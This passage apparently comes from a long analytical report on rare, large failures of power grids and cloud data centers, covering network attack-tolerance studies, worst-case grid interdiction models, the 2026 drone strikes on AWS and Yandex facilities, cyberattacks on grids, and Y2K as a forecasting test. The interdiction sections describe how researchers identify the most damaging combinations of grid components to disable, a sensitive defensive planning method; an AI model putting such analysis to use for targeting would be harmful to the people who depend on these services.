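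In the network with hubs, removing 5 percent of the nodes at random did not increase the average route length, because nearly all the removed nodes had few connections. Removing the best-connected 5 percent doubled that length. In the more even network, random and targeted removal differed little in their effects.

"Error and attack tolerance of complex networks" (2000) reports a test on a map of the Internet that contained 6,209 separately run networks. Removing a random 2.5 percent of them did not change the average route length, but removing the best-connected 2.5 percent more than tripled it. Removing about 3 percent, again starting with the best-connected, broke the map into fragments. The map is more than 25 years old, so these percentages may not apply to today's Internet.

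Albert and colleagues think hubs explain why global network outages are rare even though routers often fail. If so, the same structure that gives these networks a good accident record also makes them seriously vulnerable to attack. A planner can therefore learn very little about what a deliberate attack would do from decades of harmless accidents on such a network.

However, route length is a poor guide to whether customers have power. Two earlier studies of the American grid used models of this kind on similar data and reached opposite conclusions about whether attacks on heavily or lightly used nodes would do more damage. In *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?*, Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010) explain why topological models, which contain only the connections between nodes, can mislead. Many of these models move a failed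 node's load to its nearest neighbors. In a real grid, power redistributes over all the remaining paths according to physical laws, so lines farther away may take on extra load while a neighbor takes none.

Their own model calculates these flows, disconnects overloaded lines, and repeats both steps until the cascade stops. They applied it to 40 areas of the eastern North American grid, removing ten nodes at a time.

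| Ten nodes removed | Average blackout |
|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 20% |
| Carrying the most power | 72% |
| Carrying the least power | 5% |

A planner who used random failures to estimate the damage from an attack on the busiest nodes would underestimate it by a factor of 3.6. The table also contradicts the study that found lightly used nodes more dangerous.

Hines and colleagues compared the blackout sizes with a topological measure, the share of generators that nodes could no longer reach. The correlation was 0.48 over all the simulations and only 0.21 for random failures. Many disturbances that cut off less than a tenth of those connections still caused very large blackouts. The worst attack also differed between the models, so a company that relied on a map of its wiring could spend money protecting the wrong substations. Judging by the power-flow model, protecting the busiest and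 best-connected substations is probably good value.

### Searching for the worst attack

Attacking the busiest nodes is a rule of thumb, and attacking another combination might do more damage. There are about 1.8 billion ways to remove five lines from a grid with 186, too many to simulate each one in detail.

Salmeron, Wood and Baldick (2004), in *Analysis of Electric Grid Security Under Terrorist Threat*, treat the search for the most harmful attack as a problem with two levels. At the outer level, an attacker with limited resources chooses which components to disable to cause as much disruption as possible. At the inner level, the grid operator sees the damage and responds by adjusting power plants and cutting off customers at the lowest cost. The solution is the attack that does the most harm after the operator's best response.

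They tested the method on a standard test grid with a demand of 2,850 MW. Counting the time needed for repairs, the worst attack they found left 557,712 megawatt-hours of demand unserved, about as much as the whole grid uses in eight days. When they assumed that two of the substations could not be damaged, the worst attack they found left 272,160 megawatt-hours unserved, about half as much. They could not have used outage statistics to work out which two substations to protect.

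The total harm from an attack depended considerably on repair time. One attack initially cut off 1,373 MW and another 1,258 MW, but the second did more total harm because it damaged equipment that the researchers assumed would take 32 days to replace, compared with three days for an overhead line. A record that lists only the megawatts lost would make the first attack look worse.

These estimates could be too low, because the search method isn't guaranteed to find the worst attack and the model ignores cascading failures. They could also be too high, because the model assumes an attacker who knows the grid perfectly and makes no mistakes. The method estimates the size of a loss but not how likely anyone is to cause it.

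Later work addresses some of the gaps. Salmeron, Wood and Baldick (2009), in *Worst-Case Interdiction Analysis of Large-Scale Electric Power Grids*, extended the approach to large grids, with calculations for successive stages of repair. Chio, Sundar and colleagues (2026), in *A Decoupled Approach for Modeling N-k Interdiction with Induced Failures*, examined what happens immediately after an attack. The older models go straight from the intact grid to its state after the operator has responded. They can underestimate the damage because automatic protection may disconnect more equipment before the operator can act.

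In their version, the attacker disables a first group of lines, a separate simulation calculates which others fail as a result, and then the operator responds. Because the simulation is separate, engineers can replace it with a more detailed one without rebuilding the rest of the model. An attack model that left out automatic responses would miss most of what happened in the Iberian blackout and the data-center losses in Virginia.

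Researchers are also trying to make the calculations faster and more general. *Sparse Neural Approximations for Bilevel Adversarial Problems in Power Grids* (2025) applies neural networks to these two-level problems, and *Vulnerability Analysis Evaluating Bilevel Optimal Power Flow Approaches for Multiple Load Cases* (2025) covers more than one level of demand.

### The drone strikes on AWS

AWS gives each availability zone its own power, cooling and network connections so that a region can keep working if one zone fails. But the zones have to be fairly close together to keep copies of data up to date, so they are exposed to the same war.

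On 1 March 2026, a day after the United States and Israel began air strikes on Iran, Iranian drones hit AWS facilities in the Gulf. Two of the three AWS zones in the United Arab Emirates went offline, and an explosion near a site in Bahrain damaged one zone there, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. Uptime Institute called the strikes the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale cloud provider, one of the few companies with the largest data center networks.

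Like the service with three sites, the UAE region could survive the loss of one zone but not two. Several large UAE banks, two payment firms, the data company Snowflake, and the ride and delivery service Careem reported disruptions. Goel (2026) reports in *Amazon Web Services' data centres in UAE, Bahrain damaged by drone strikes* that the third zone kept running, but some of its services had problems because they depended on the other two.

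The strikes damaged buildings and power supplies, and water from the fire-suppression systems caused more damage. Engineers started with the storage and database services because many other services rely on them. Where they could, they used software changes to work around the damage. AWS warned that some services could not return until workers had repaired the buildings, and that operations might stay unpredictable while the fighting continued.

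In April a second zone in Bahrain failed, and the whole region went offline. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) reports that on 15 September AWS announced it could not recover data stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the three UAE zones. The company was still working on the other two UAE zones. The damage in Bahrain "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand", according to a statement in The Times of Israel's *Amazon's AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*. AWS promised to give its next update on Bahrain in early 2027.

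When AWS made that announcement, the disruption in the Gulf had gone on for 198 days since the first strikes. The completed outages on Control Plane's list for 2026 all lasted less than a day, as did Microsoft's in November. Under a power law with exponent 1, only about one in 200 outages that last at least a day would reach 198 days.

The difference comes from the kind of damage. After most cloud outages the machines still work, so engineers can reverse a change or restart the servers. In the Gulf they had to replace buildings and equipment in a war zone. Permanent data loss has no duration to record, because that part of the outage never ends. An average of only completed outages leaves out the Gulf regions, the longest cases on the list.

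For most customers the disruption was much shorter. AWS began advising customers in Bahrain to move after it lost the first zone there in March, and most had moved before the region failed in April. *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that most customers across both countries resumed work in other regions by restoring backups or copying data they could still reach. If both zones in Bahrain had failed on the same day instead of weeks apart, customers without a copy elsewhere would have had no chance to make one.

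The attack also shows that a clean record is weak evidence about the risk of deliberate harm. AWS began selling cloud services in 2006. Twenty years without a military attack on a provider of this size would have put the 95 percent upper limit on the attack rate at about 0.15 a year, but the rate changed within a day when the war began.

### Strikes on Yandex

Seven months later, between 8 and 11 October 2026, Ukrainian drones hit three of the six data centers of Yandex, another large cloud company, which also runs Russia's most popular search engine and payment, taxi and delivery services. Two of the three shut down completely, and the other lost part of its equipment, according to Antoniuk (2026) in *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia*.

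If each of the six sites had a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing during those four days, and the failures were independent, the chance of losing at least three would be about 1 in 50 million. That calculation is correct for accidents but does not apply here, because Ukraine chose the sites as targets in response to Russian strikes on its own data centers.

Yandex's cloud had about 64,000 business customers. The strikes on its data centers disrupted news websites, a restaurant chain's app, an airport and blood sugar monitoring services for people with diabetes, according to Meduza's *Ukraine knocked out key Yandex data centers* (2026). Some people could not reach the money in their Yandex accounts, and users in several neighboring countries could not order taxis or food.

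The three sites had a combined capacity of about 115 MW. In July 2026, Virginia's data centers cut their demand on the grid by more than 30 times that amount, but their computers kept running on backup power and the public barely noticed. Megawatts are the right measure for balancing supply and demand on a grid, but a poor guide to how many people lose a service.

The struck sites housed all three supercomputers that Yandex uses to train AI models. The company has not disclosed whether the supercomputers were damaged. The third strike interrupted Yandex's AI services for language, speech and image recognition, according to The Free Press Journal's *Drones Strike Third Yandex Data Centre, Disrupts 80+ Services Across Russia*. The strike also damaged electrical substations in the city of Vladimir, so power and computing failed there together.

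Replacing the equipment could take up to six months, according to a source of the newspaper Kommersant quoted in Infobae's *Ucrania golpeó tres centros de datos de Yandex y desató apagones digitales* (2026). Yandex advised its customers not to rely only on switching between parts of its own cloud, and arranged for three competitors to help take them on. It also changed its terms to exclude liability for outages caused by drone and other attacks. A customer's insurer therefore can't assume it will recover the cost from the cloud company.

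Ukraine's experience suggests that spreading data out can help. Russian strikes in September damaged at least six Ukrainian data centers, and one attack cut off fixed-line internet for about 100,000 households. But Ukraine's network is less centralized than Russia's, and Infobae reports that AWS stores data for more than 60 Ukrainian government bodies. The comparison with Russia is rough because the Ukrainian sites may have been smaller and the damage less severe.

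### Cyberattacks on power and business

Cyberattacks have so far caused much shorter blackouts than missile and drone attacks. In December 2015, a cyberattack on Ukrainian power distributors cut off about 225,000 customers for up to six hours. Another, a year later, cut power to part of Kyiv for about an hour. In 2015, Ukrainian crews went to substations and restored power by hand, which requires people who still know how to run the grid without its automation.

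The 2015 attack was unusual for its cause, but the size of the blackout would not stand out in the regional planner's log. If outage sizes follow a power law with exponent 1, about one in 22 of the logged outages, or nearly one a year, affects more than 225,000 customers. Russian missile and drone strikes on Ukraine's grid since 2022 have done far more damage, causing power cuts that recurred for months as crews repaired equipment and new strikes destroyed it.

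In June 2017, malicious software known as NotPetya spread from Ukraine to companies around the world. It was the most expensive cyberattack of this kind, and it mostly hit businesses. The US government later put the damage at more than $10 billion, and the shipping company Maersk had to rebuild tens of thousands of computers. The attack caused a global common-mode failure because companies that had nothing to do with the conflict in Ukraine had the same software weaknesses, so an insurer who looked only at which companies had enemies would have missed most of the victims.

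In December 2025, attackers struck about 30 Polish wind and solar sites and a large plant that supplies heat to almost half a million people. Operators lost contact with equipment at some of the sites, but the attack caused no blackout, and the heat stayed on. A log of outages would not include the attack, so a planner would have to look for it among near misses.

### What limits attackers, and what AI may change

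These dangers are real but probably easy to exaggerate. An attacker who wants to black out a region through its computers needs to understand the region's particular equipment, get access to it and have a reason to accept the consequences. Very few groups meet all three conditions. In more than a decade of attempts, no publicly known cyberattack has caused a blackout that lasted for days. The two-level models assume an attacker with perfect knowledge, which no attacker in the real cases seems to have had.

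AI could weaken the first of these limits. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has found that leading models can carry out longer and harder cyber tasks than earlier ones and are improving quickly. Its results measure ability under test conditions. They don't show how often an attack on a working power grid would succeed, because a real operator can notice an intrusion and respond, and may be able to run equipment by hand.

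Defenders use AI too, and they have the advantage of being able to examine their own systems openly and fix what they find, as Microsoft did in its large October 2026 update. If AI tripled the number of attempted attacks but better defenses cut the success rate to a third of its previous level, the expected number of successful attacks would stay the same. The balance will probably differ between industries, because a cloud company can update its software within days, while a utility may have control equipment that is decades old and hard to take out of service.

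Motive is the hardest of the three limits to estimate from a record. A capable government may hold back for years because it fears retaliation, and those years without attacks are weak evidence of what it would do in a war. The strikes on AWS needed no advance in AI. Iran already had drones, and the start of the war gave it a reason to use them against data centers. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they chose the Bahrain site because AWS ran US military work there. AWS declined to comment on that claim.

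The growth of AI may give attackers more reason to strike. In late March the Revolutionary Guards published a list of 18 companies as possible targets, including American technology firms and G42, the UAE company leading a planned 5,000 MW AI campus. In October the speaker of Iran's parliament threatened governments and investors that support AI companies involved in military action against Iran, according to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026). Concentrating computing in one place makes that place more valuable to an enemy, so the chance of an attack can rise together with the damage it would do. Accident statistics lack this link because lightning is no more likely to strike a data center that many customers depend on.

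Construction on more than $100 billion of large AI projects in the Gulf has generally continued, though insurance costs have risen sharply. The UAE is considering spreading its planned campus over several sites and putting some of it underground, but has not made a final decision.

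## The year 2000 computer problem as a forecasting test

The year 2000 computer problem, or Y2K, is the closest completed case to a failure of shared AI models. The same fault was in a large share of the world's computers, there had been no earlier failure on that scale to count, and forecasters published probabilities that anyone can now compare with the outcome. Y2K differed from attacks and most software faults in that engineers knew years in advance when it would cause trouble.

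### The two-digit date

Many programs stored a date as six digits, two each for the year, month and day, so 5 March 1998 became 980305. This made sense in the 1960s, when programmers kept records on punched cards with 80 columns and computer memory was expensive. Few of them expected their programs to run until 2000. Engineers interviewed for Columbia Engineering's *Y2K oral history* recall that many early databases copied the layout of the cards.

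Storing years as two digits gave wrong answers once a calculation crossed into the new century. A program that subtracts the year of birth from the current year gives an age of 4 in 1999 for a child born in 1995, but −95 a year later. A program that checks expiry dates may treat a credit card valid until 2000 as expired in 1900. *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017) describes related faults, such as personal computers that would reset their clocks to 1980 and programs that used the year 99 to mark the end of a file.

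Payroll systems, factory controllers, lifts and card terminals could all contain the year 2000 fault. Programs that processed future dates ran into it early, as some card terminals did when banks issued cards that expired in 2000, but the date change could trigger it in many other systems at once. Backup equipment offered little protection against this common-mode failure. An international coordination center warned in 1999 that a backup controller usually had the same design as the main one and would fail with it. People also feared coupling between systems, because a repaired computer could still receive wrong dates from a supplier's unrepaired one.

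### What forecasters expected

Yardeni, a Wall Street economist at Deutsche Bank, put the chance of a severe global recession at 30 percent in July 1997 and 40 percent that November. He raised it to 60 percent in *Year 2000 Recession?* (Yardeni, 1998), and to 70 percent by July 1998, according to American Banker's *Deutsche Bank Economist Sees 70% Chance Year-2000 Glitch Will Cause*. He had in mind a slump like that of 1973–74, lasting at least a year.

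Yardeni called his figures subjective and unscientific. He based them mainly on progress reports from the US government because he had no similar reports for businesses, and he assumed the government's slow pace was fairly typical. The reports could show how many systems would not be ready, but not how much harm those systems would do.

Bruce Webster, a software executive who had written a Y2K survival guide, assigned probabilities to eleven levels of severity. He revised them in *Darker Than You Think* (Webster 1999) after reading a US Senate committee's first report on the problem, published in March 1999. The table combines his levels into four groups.

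| Outcome in the United States | Before the report | After the report |
|---|---|---|
| A bump in the road, or nothing | About 5% | Under 1% |
| Worse than a bump, but no recession | 60% | 30% |
| A recession like those of 1982 or the early 1970s | 25% | 55% |
| Something worse | About 10% | About 15% |

The committee was calmer than Webster. It expected minor problems at home and the most serious trouble abroad, according to Internet Scout's *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*. John Koskinen, who led the US government's Y2K effort, reported that economists generally expected a loss of only 0.2 or 0.3 percent of American output and saw no risk of a recession (Everything Zoomer's *U.S. expert nixes Y2K recession*).

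The research firm Gartner expected 30 to 50 percent of companies worldwide to have at least one failure in an essential system. Forrester, another research firm, expected serious failures of this kind at 300 of the world's largest corporations, according to Archives of IT.

### What it cost and what failed

*Y2K Aftermath* (2000), published by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem two months after the date change, is the fullest official account of the outcome. It cites a Commerce Department estimate that American government and business spent about $100 billion on the problem, including $8.34 billion by the federal government. Two research firms put the American total higher, at $134 billion and at $150 to 225 billion. Worldwide estimates run from $320 billion to $500 billion, and the upper figure came from a Newsweek journalist.

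The committee found hundreds of computer problems but no serious disruption. About $50 million in Medicare payments arrived a day late, 800 slot machines in Delaware shut down, and equipment in many hospitals around the world showed the wrong date. A fault cut a Ukrainian nuclear plant's output by 45 percent. The committee did not verify each incident or confirm that Y2K had caused it.

Repairs caused some of the worst trouble. Thomas reports that a faulty fix stopped the Pentagon from processing satellite intelligence for two and a half hours, and that the Pentagon received very little data from five satellites for several days afterwards. An Australian utility that had rushed in a replacement system could not send accurate bills, ran out of money and had to be rescued by the state government.

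The most harmful failure on his list began in January 2000, when a laboratory program used by nine British hospitals started calculating pregnant women's dates of birth incorrectly. More than 150 women got wrong results from a screening test for Down's syndrome, and some at high risk were told they needed no further tests. The fault went undetected until a health visitor noticed an unusual number of babies with the condition.

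The lists are incomplete, because companies and governments had no reason to publicize their failures. The Senate committee noted that 32 countries, including Britain, Germany and Australia, reported no incidents to the international center, even though reliable news services had found many there. Senator Robert Bennett, the committee's chairman, said many people abroad were embarrassed (Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*). But a long power failure or a bank collapse would have been very hard to hide.

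### Whether the repairs were necessary

The economist John Quiggin argued in Australian newspapers in 1999 that the danger was exaggerated. *The Y2K scare* (Quiggin 2005) concludes that most of the money spent on the problem was wasted. He favored repairing a few critical systems in advance and fixing the rest only if they failed, a policy known as "fix on failure".

His main evidence is that those who prepared little had hardly any more trouble than those who prepared more. Italy's official Y2K body did not meet until February 1999, and a British task force advised travelers to stay away from Italy and Germany for five weeks around the new year. Yet Italy got through the date change without serious disruption. So did small businesses and schools in English-speaking countries, although many of these organizations had done nothing to prepare.

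Quiggin also thinks the sceptics had enough evidence by mid-1999. Gartner had estimated that 35 percent of Y2K failures would happen during 1999, which implies about twice as many in 2000. Nobody had reported a failure of a critical system in 1999, so his best estimate for 2000 was also zero. That estimate is reasonable, but zero is a weak upper limit, because by the method for failures that have never happened, zero failures in 1999 are compatible with an expected number as high as five or six in 2000.

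He makes a similar argument from leap years, which must have caused many date errors since the 1960s without attracting publicity. At least one error was serious, however. On 31 December 1996, the 366th day of the year, a formula in an aluminum plant's control system produced a zero that the program could not handle, and the plant shut down with damage to its equipment. Staff at a sister plant in Tasmania heard about it in time to switch to manual control.

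Thomas led the accounting firm Deloitte's international Y2K work, so he had a professional stake in the other side of the argument. His case rests on faults that engineers found before any harm was done. A Swedish nuclear utility tested its reactor's computers by setting them to 1 January 2000, and the computers shut the reactor down. Chrysler ran the same test at a car plant, and the security system stopped anyone from entering or leaving. Britain's Rapier anti-aircraft missiles would not have fired.

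Thomas believes late starters caught up because suppliers had already corrected their products and programmers had built tools that found and repaired two-digit dates automatically. In 1996, repairs cost an estimated $1 to $2 per line of code, and experts expected the cost to exceed $4 by 1998 as programmers became scarce. Instead it fell to a few cents, so a country that began in 1999 could repair far more code with each dollar than one that began in 1996.

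He accepts that suppliers, consultants and headline writers exaggerated the threat to some extent. He also says computer systems depended on one another less than people had feared, so individual failures did not cascade.

### Countries as a natural experiment

In a natural experiment, circumstances divide people or places into groups much as a researcher would. Before the year 2000, some countries prepared heavily and others lightly, but all faced the same date change. Differences in timing or in the basic fault therefore can't explain differences in their outcomes. The comparison also covers whole economies, so it would have shown failures spreading from one system to another, which no test of a single machine could reveal.

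Even the lightly prepared countries had done a good deal of preparation. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which operated under the United Nations with World Bank money, compared 1999 spending per telephone line, to adjust roughly for how much technology each country used. In the figures Thomas reproduces, the United States spent about $195 per line, Italy $97 and Venezuela $38. The gap over the whole decade was probably wider, because the United States started earlier. Even so, Italy is an example of a smaller program aimed at critical systems, which is close to what Quiggin recommends, and it can't show what would have happened with no repairs.

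Another problem is that countries that depended more on computers generally spent more, so those that spent little may also have been less exposed. Quiggin replies that Italy had computers everywhere, and that less advanced countries should have suffered more because they relied on older programs. His first point is convincing for Italy. The second is less certain, since a country with old software may also have had more staff who could do the work by hand, and the Senate committee found that many organizations abroad switched to manual operation over the new year.

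Shared suppliers make it especially hard to compare countries, because repairs in one country protected others. Suppose each country's computers started with 1,000 serious faults, and updates from international suppliers removed 900 of them everywhere. One country then fixed 90 of the remaining 100 and another fixed 50. The first would enter 2000 with 10 faults and the second with 50. That difference could easily go unnoticed if companies kept quiet about their failures. Someone comparing the two countries might conclude that repairs hardly mattered, even though they had removed at least 95 percent of the faults in each. Outage logs have a similar limitation, because they don't show the failures that grid operators prevented.

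Quiggin asks why Australia did not copy Italy if this kind of borrowing worked so well. Doing so might have been cheaper for one country of Australia's size, but it would not have worked if every country had waited, because nobody would have built the tools.

### Evidence that could settle it

A better comparison would use organizations in the same country that ran the same software, some with the update and some without. The Senate committee's list contains a few such cases. Merchants who had not installed a free update to CyberCash, a payment program, charged some customers twice. A small trucking firm in Portland skipped an update and lost access to its accounts. In Kazakhstan, air conditioning and elevators failed in government buildings without the manufacturer's upgrade. These cases show that the faults were real and the updates worked, but that the consequences of not updating were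 often tolerable.

Tests on a complete set of equipment would also help, because the Swedish reactor and the Chrysler plant are famous partly for their dramatic results. The food company Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers and found that 83 used dates. About three of those had a problem, or 0.4 percent of all the controllers tested. Someone would still have to work out what each of the three would have done if left unfixed, and how long a repair would have taken.

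"Fix on failure" works only if there are enough people to make the repairs. Gartner expected a typical critical failure to last three days. Webster doubted this because it seemed to assume that everyone could make repairs at once. If 1,000 companies each need a three-day repair and only 100 teams can do the work, the last company waits a month for its repair to be finished. Quiggin can answer that few companies would need a team, and that failures would be spread over many months. The Down's syndrome tests are a harder case for him, because a failure has to be noticed before anyone can fix it.

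Hardly anyone has collected evidence of this kind. The Australian government's final report on its program was 17 pages long and did not compare costs with benefits. Twenty-five years later, Quiggin writes in *Y2K* that there has been almost no serious peer-reviewed research and that few people have changed their minds. On the present evidence, both sides are probably partly right. Repairs prevented some serious failures, and much of the later spending on minor systems achieved little.

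### Judging a forecast that prompts its own prevention

If a warning leads people to repair the fault, a quiet outcome could mean that the warning was wrong or that it worked. The two possibilities are easier to separate when the forecast is split into its parts:

P(crisis) = P(crisis | repairs) × P(repairs) + P(crisis | no repairs) × P(no repairs)

Some Y2K warnings were only about what would happen without repairs. Dodd (1997), in *Prepared Testimony of U.S. Senator Christopher Dodd (D-CT)*, predicted devastation "without dramatic efforts today". Koskinen said after the date change that the world as people knew it would have ended if work had stopped in early 1998. The quiet outcome can't test either claim, because people made the effort.

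Yardeni put the chance of a global recession in 2000 at 70 percent. That figure already allowed for a great deal of repair, because he expected most systems to be ready in time. No global recession came, which counts moderately against his forecast. He had given that outcome a 30 percent chance, while the economists who saw no risk had given it nearly 100 percent. An observer who had trusted Yardeni and those economists equally should afterwards trust the economists by about 77 to 23.

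Webster's forecast is easier to judge because he gave a probability for each level of severity. If the outcome was a bump in the road, he had given it a 5 percent chance before reading 160 pages of official evidence and less than 1 percent afterwards, so the reading made his forecast at least five times worse.

Yardeni hoped to be wrong and was willing to lower his odds if progress improved. In *How high a penalty try global recession*, he told a meeting at the BIS that preparing for the worst cases might avoid some of them. A fair score would therefore use a forecaster's last estimate before 1 January 2000, by which time most of the repairs were done.

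Warnings can also cause harm. Yardeni thought a recession might begin in 1999 if the public became alarmed, and Australia's Treasury advised that a loss of confidence was the greatest immediate threat, according to The Canberra Times' *Treasury's call for calm was lost in Y2K clamour*.

Forecasters can make their warnings easier to check by including something that people can measure before the predicted event. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts expected 2 to 3 percent of embedded chips, the small processors inside other equipment, to fail. Tests in the last months of 1999 put the figure at 0.001 percent. The British government estimated that there were about 7 billion embedded systems worldwide in 1996. Based on that estimate, the expected number of failures fell from at least 140 million to about 70,000 before 2000 began. Anyone whose forecast depended on the chips then had good reason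 to lower it.

### Acting before the evidence is in

The precautionary principle holds that people should act against a serious danger before its extent is certain. Phillimore and Davison (2002), in *A precautionary tale*, consider Y2K an unexpected example because companies and governments that routinely opposed precaution on environmental problems such as global warming strongly supported it for Y2K. Phillimore and Davison also found little discussion afterwards of whether the expense was justified, and the most common response was that it had been worth it to be on the safe side.

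Quiggin explains this partly by how managers expected to be blamed. A manager who argued for waiting would get little credit if nothing happened, but could face a lawsuit if a system failed. Repairing everything carried almost no risk for the manager, because if nothing failed, the repairs would appear to have worked.

Precaution can justify the first part of a program without justifying all of it. Yardeni estimated that a repeat of the 1973–74 recession would cost the United States $300 billion in output. Suppose the first $50 billion of repairs, on critical systems, cut the chance of that recession by 30 percentage points, and the next $50 billion cut it by three. The first half would save an expected $90 billion and the second only $9 billion. The program as a whole would roughly break even, although the second half was a poor investment. Companies also gained upgraded computers and better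 records of what they owned, but they could have paid for those without a crisis.

### How far the comparison reaches

Y2K is a single observation of a worldwide common-mode fault that people had years to repair. It can't give a useful upper bound on the probability that an unannounced fault in a widely used AI model causes a disaster.

The fixed deadline helped in several ways. Auditors could demand proof of readiness by a certain day, and the US emergency agency had about 800 people on duty over the new year. When the systems that report runway visibility at British airfields shut down at 4 a.m. on 1 January, no one was flying. By contrast, Microsoft's 2026 outage began on a working day, and engineers had no reason to expect it in the months before.

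Programmers also knew to look for two-digit years. They could search millions of lines of code for them, and a tool that worked for one company usually worked for the next. Researchers can measure how often AI models share mistakes on a set of questions, but they don't have a list of the situations in which those mistakes would cause an outage. Thomas argued in 2017 that supply chains had become more tightly coupled since 1999 and that more systems relied on identical software. If he is right, the slack that kept Y2K failures from spreading may no longer exist.

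A date repair was easier to test than an AI model is. In 1997 the British standards body published four rules, including one that no current date may interrupt a system's operation. Engineers could set a clock forward and see whether a system passed. No equivalent test can establish that a model will respond well to every emergency on a power grid. The data-center losses in Virginia are closer to Y2K in this respect. Engineers know that equipment that counts voltage dips can disconnect a site, and they can test new settings by simulating six dips in 90 seconds, although they don't know when the next fault will occur.

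## Whether redundancy and monitoring reduce the largest failures

Y2K repairs dealt with a fault that programmers knew how to find. Companies and utilities also prepare for faults they haven't identified, mainly by installing backup equipment and monitoring their systems to respond early. If these safeguards improve as fast as AI adds new risks, past outage records could still predict future failures accurately, or even overstate them. There is good evidence that safeguards make ordinary outages rarer and shorter, but much less evidence that they limit the largest ones.

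### Data centers

Every year, Uptime Institute asks data-center operators whether they have had an outage with a real impact in the past three years. The share answering yes fell from 74 percent in 2020 to 50 percent in 2025. About 750 operators answer in most years, so chance can't explain a fall that large, though it could easily explain the latest step, from 53 to 50 percent. The three-year periods also overlap, so an outage in early 2023 could count in three surveys.

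Serious outages did not become rarer between 2024 and 2025. Of the operators who had an outage, 9 percent rated their worst one as serious or severe in 2024 and 10 percent did in 2025, or 4.8 and 5.0 percent of all operators. Only about eleven operators in the 2025 survey put their worst outage in the top category, too few to show whether the largest outages are changing.

Outages per data center and per megawatt are falling, but the total number of outages is still rising, according to Uptime Institute's *Improving outage trends mask growing risks* (2026). An insurer that covers the whole industry therefore has more outages to pay for, even though a company that rents space at one site benefits from the lower rate.

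Of the publicly reported outages in 2025, 55 percent ended within 12 hours, but the share lasting more than 48 hours rose for the second year in a row. Uptime Institute links this partly to damaged fiber and undersea cables, which crews have to repair physically. It rates the accuracy of its public data as poor because the news media mostly cover large failures of consumer services.

Operators give monitoring much of the credit for better reliability. In a 2026 survey, 53 percent of respondents named monitoring and analytics among their most effective investments of the past three years, compared with 49 percent for electrical upgrades and 36 percent for automation and controls. These are opinions, and managers who bought monitoring systems have an incentive to believe the systems worked.

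The figures are also weak evidence about the newest AI data centers. Most opened too recently to be a focus of the analysis, and companies built some of the large training sites quickly and with relatively little backup.

### Power grids

NERC's *2025 State of Reliability* (2025) tracks how often North American operators had to cut off customers because of a power shortage, and how much electricity those customers went without.

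| Year | Hours with cuts ordered by operators | Electricity not supplied (gigawatt-hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 22 | 828.1 |
| 2021 | 71 | 1,015.5 |
| 2022 | 56.5 | 96.2 |
| 2023 | 0 | 0 |
| 2024 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

This apparently large improvement could be due to chance. 2020 and 2021 account for 95 percent of the electricity not supplied over the five years, and if every year had a 60 percent chance of being bad, two good years in a row would happen 16 percent of the time.

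Other evidence makes some improvement more likely. NERC's *Grid Reliable and Resilient in 2024; However, Emerging Risks Create New Challenges* (2025) reports that transmission outages have become less severe and shorter. In 2024, Hurricanes Helene and Milton knocked out more than 400 lines and other transmission components, and over 4.7 million customers lost power. Nearly 50,000 workers from at least 34 states helped with repairs, and NERC describes the restoration as relatively quick. Preparation shortened these outages but did not prevent them. The visiting crews were also a shared backup, and fewer could have come if a storm had hit their own states in the same week.

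The grid had no significant disruptions during severe cold in early 2026, according to T&D World's *FERC, NERC Review Finds Bulk-Power System Improvements* (2026). The review credits recommendations made after earlier storms, along with emergency orders from the energy secretary that made more power plants available. But Jim Robb, NERC's chief executive, said several problems had brought the system "close to the edge". In testimony to Congress in March 2026, Robb (2026) described both good operating statistics and close calls in the same period.

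Some of the power grid's redundancy has become less reliable. Conventional power plants were unexpectedly out of service 9.2 percent of the time in 2025, compared with a historical norm of 7 to 8 percent, according to the American Public Power Association (2026). The increase compounds when several plants back one another up. If failures are independent, going from 7.5 to 9.2 percent raises the chance that three particular plants are all out at once by about 85 percent.

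Automatic switching on local power lines has some of the clearest results. When a tree brings down a line, sensors locate the fault and switches disconnect the damaged stretch. Other switches then connect the customers beyond it to a neighboring line. The US Department of Energy studied this technology at five utilities in 2013 and 2014. Compared with estimates of what would have happened without it, automatic switching reduced the number of customers who lost power by up to 45 percent and the total minutes customers spent without power by up to 51 percent.

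Switching helps only if the neighboring line is intact and has room for more load, so it does much less in a storm that damages lines across a region. Suppose the regional planner's company used it to reduce the number of customers affected by 45 percent in every outage that would otherwise affect fewer than 100,000. About 270 of the 600 logged outages would shrink to fewer than 10,000 customers and drop out of the log. The six that each affected more than a million customers would remain, and their share would rise from 1 to 1.8 percent. Large outages would be as frequent as before, but an analyst who looked only at shares might think the tail had become more dangerous.

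### AI that finds and repairs faults

AI could extend this kind of automation to faults that fixed rules don't recognize. So far, published tests mostly measure whether a model can diagnose a failure. *OpenRCA* (2025), for example, gave language models the logs and measurements from 335 failures in three large software systems. The best model at the time, Claude 3.5, found the cause of 11 percent of them. That score is out of date because current models are far more capable, but even a higher score wouldn't show how many outages a model prevents or how much shorter or smaller it makes the others.

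A repair system that works well on average could make the largest outage bigger. Suppose a company with 100 sites has 20 faults a year that would each take down one site, and an AI system fixes 18 in time. But once every ten years, it sends a wrong command that takes down all 100 sites. The average falls from 20 site outages a year to 12, while the largest outage grows from one site to 100. A much simpler automated cleanup program at Cloudflare failed in this way in February 2026, when it withdrew a quarter of the address blocks belonging to the company's customers.

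Uptime Institute expects that AI could reduce software errors but could equally introduce them. A company can limit the damage from these errors by letting the AI system act on only a few sites at a time, but this also slows the repair of a fault that affects every site.

### How a shared cause defeats backups

Two backup generators can fail together for the same reason as two AI services that share a cloud provider. Engineers often allow for shared causes with a simple formula. Let p be the chance that one unit fails, and β the share of its failures that come from a cause affecting every unit. The chance that all n units fail is then about

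βp + ((1 − β)p)^n

Adding units makes the second term smaller but leaves the first unchanged. With p at 1 percent, the results are:

| Share of failures with a shared cause (β) | Both of two units fail | All of three units fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.01% | 0.0001% |
| 1% | 0.02% | 0.01% |
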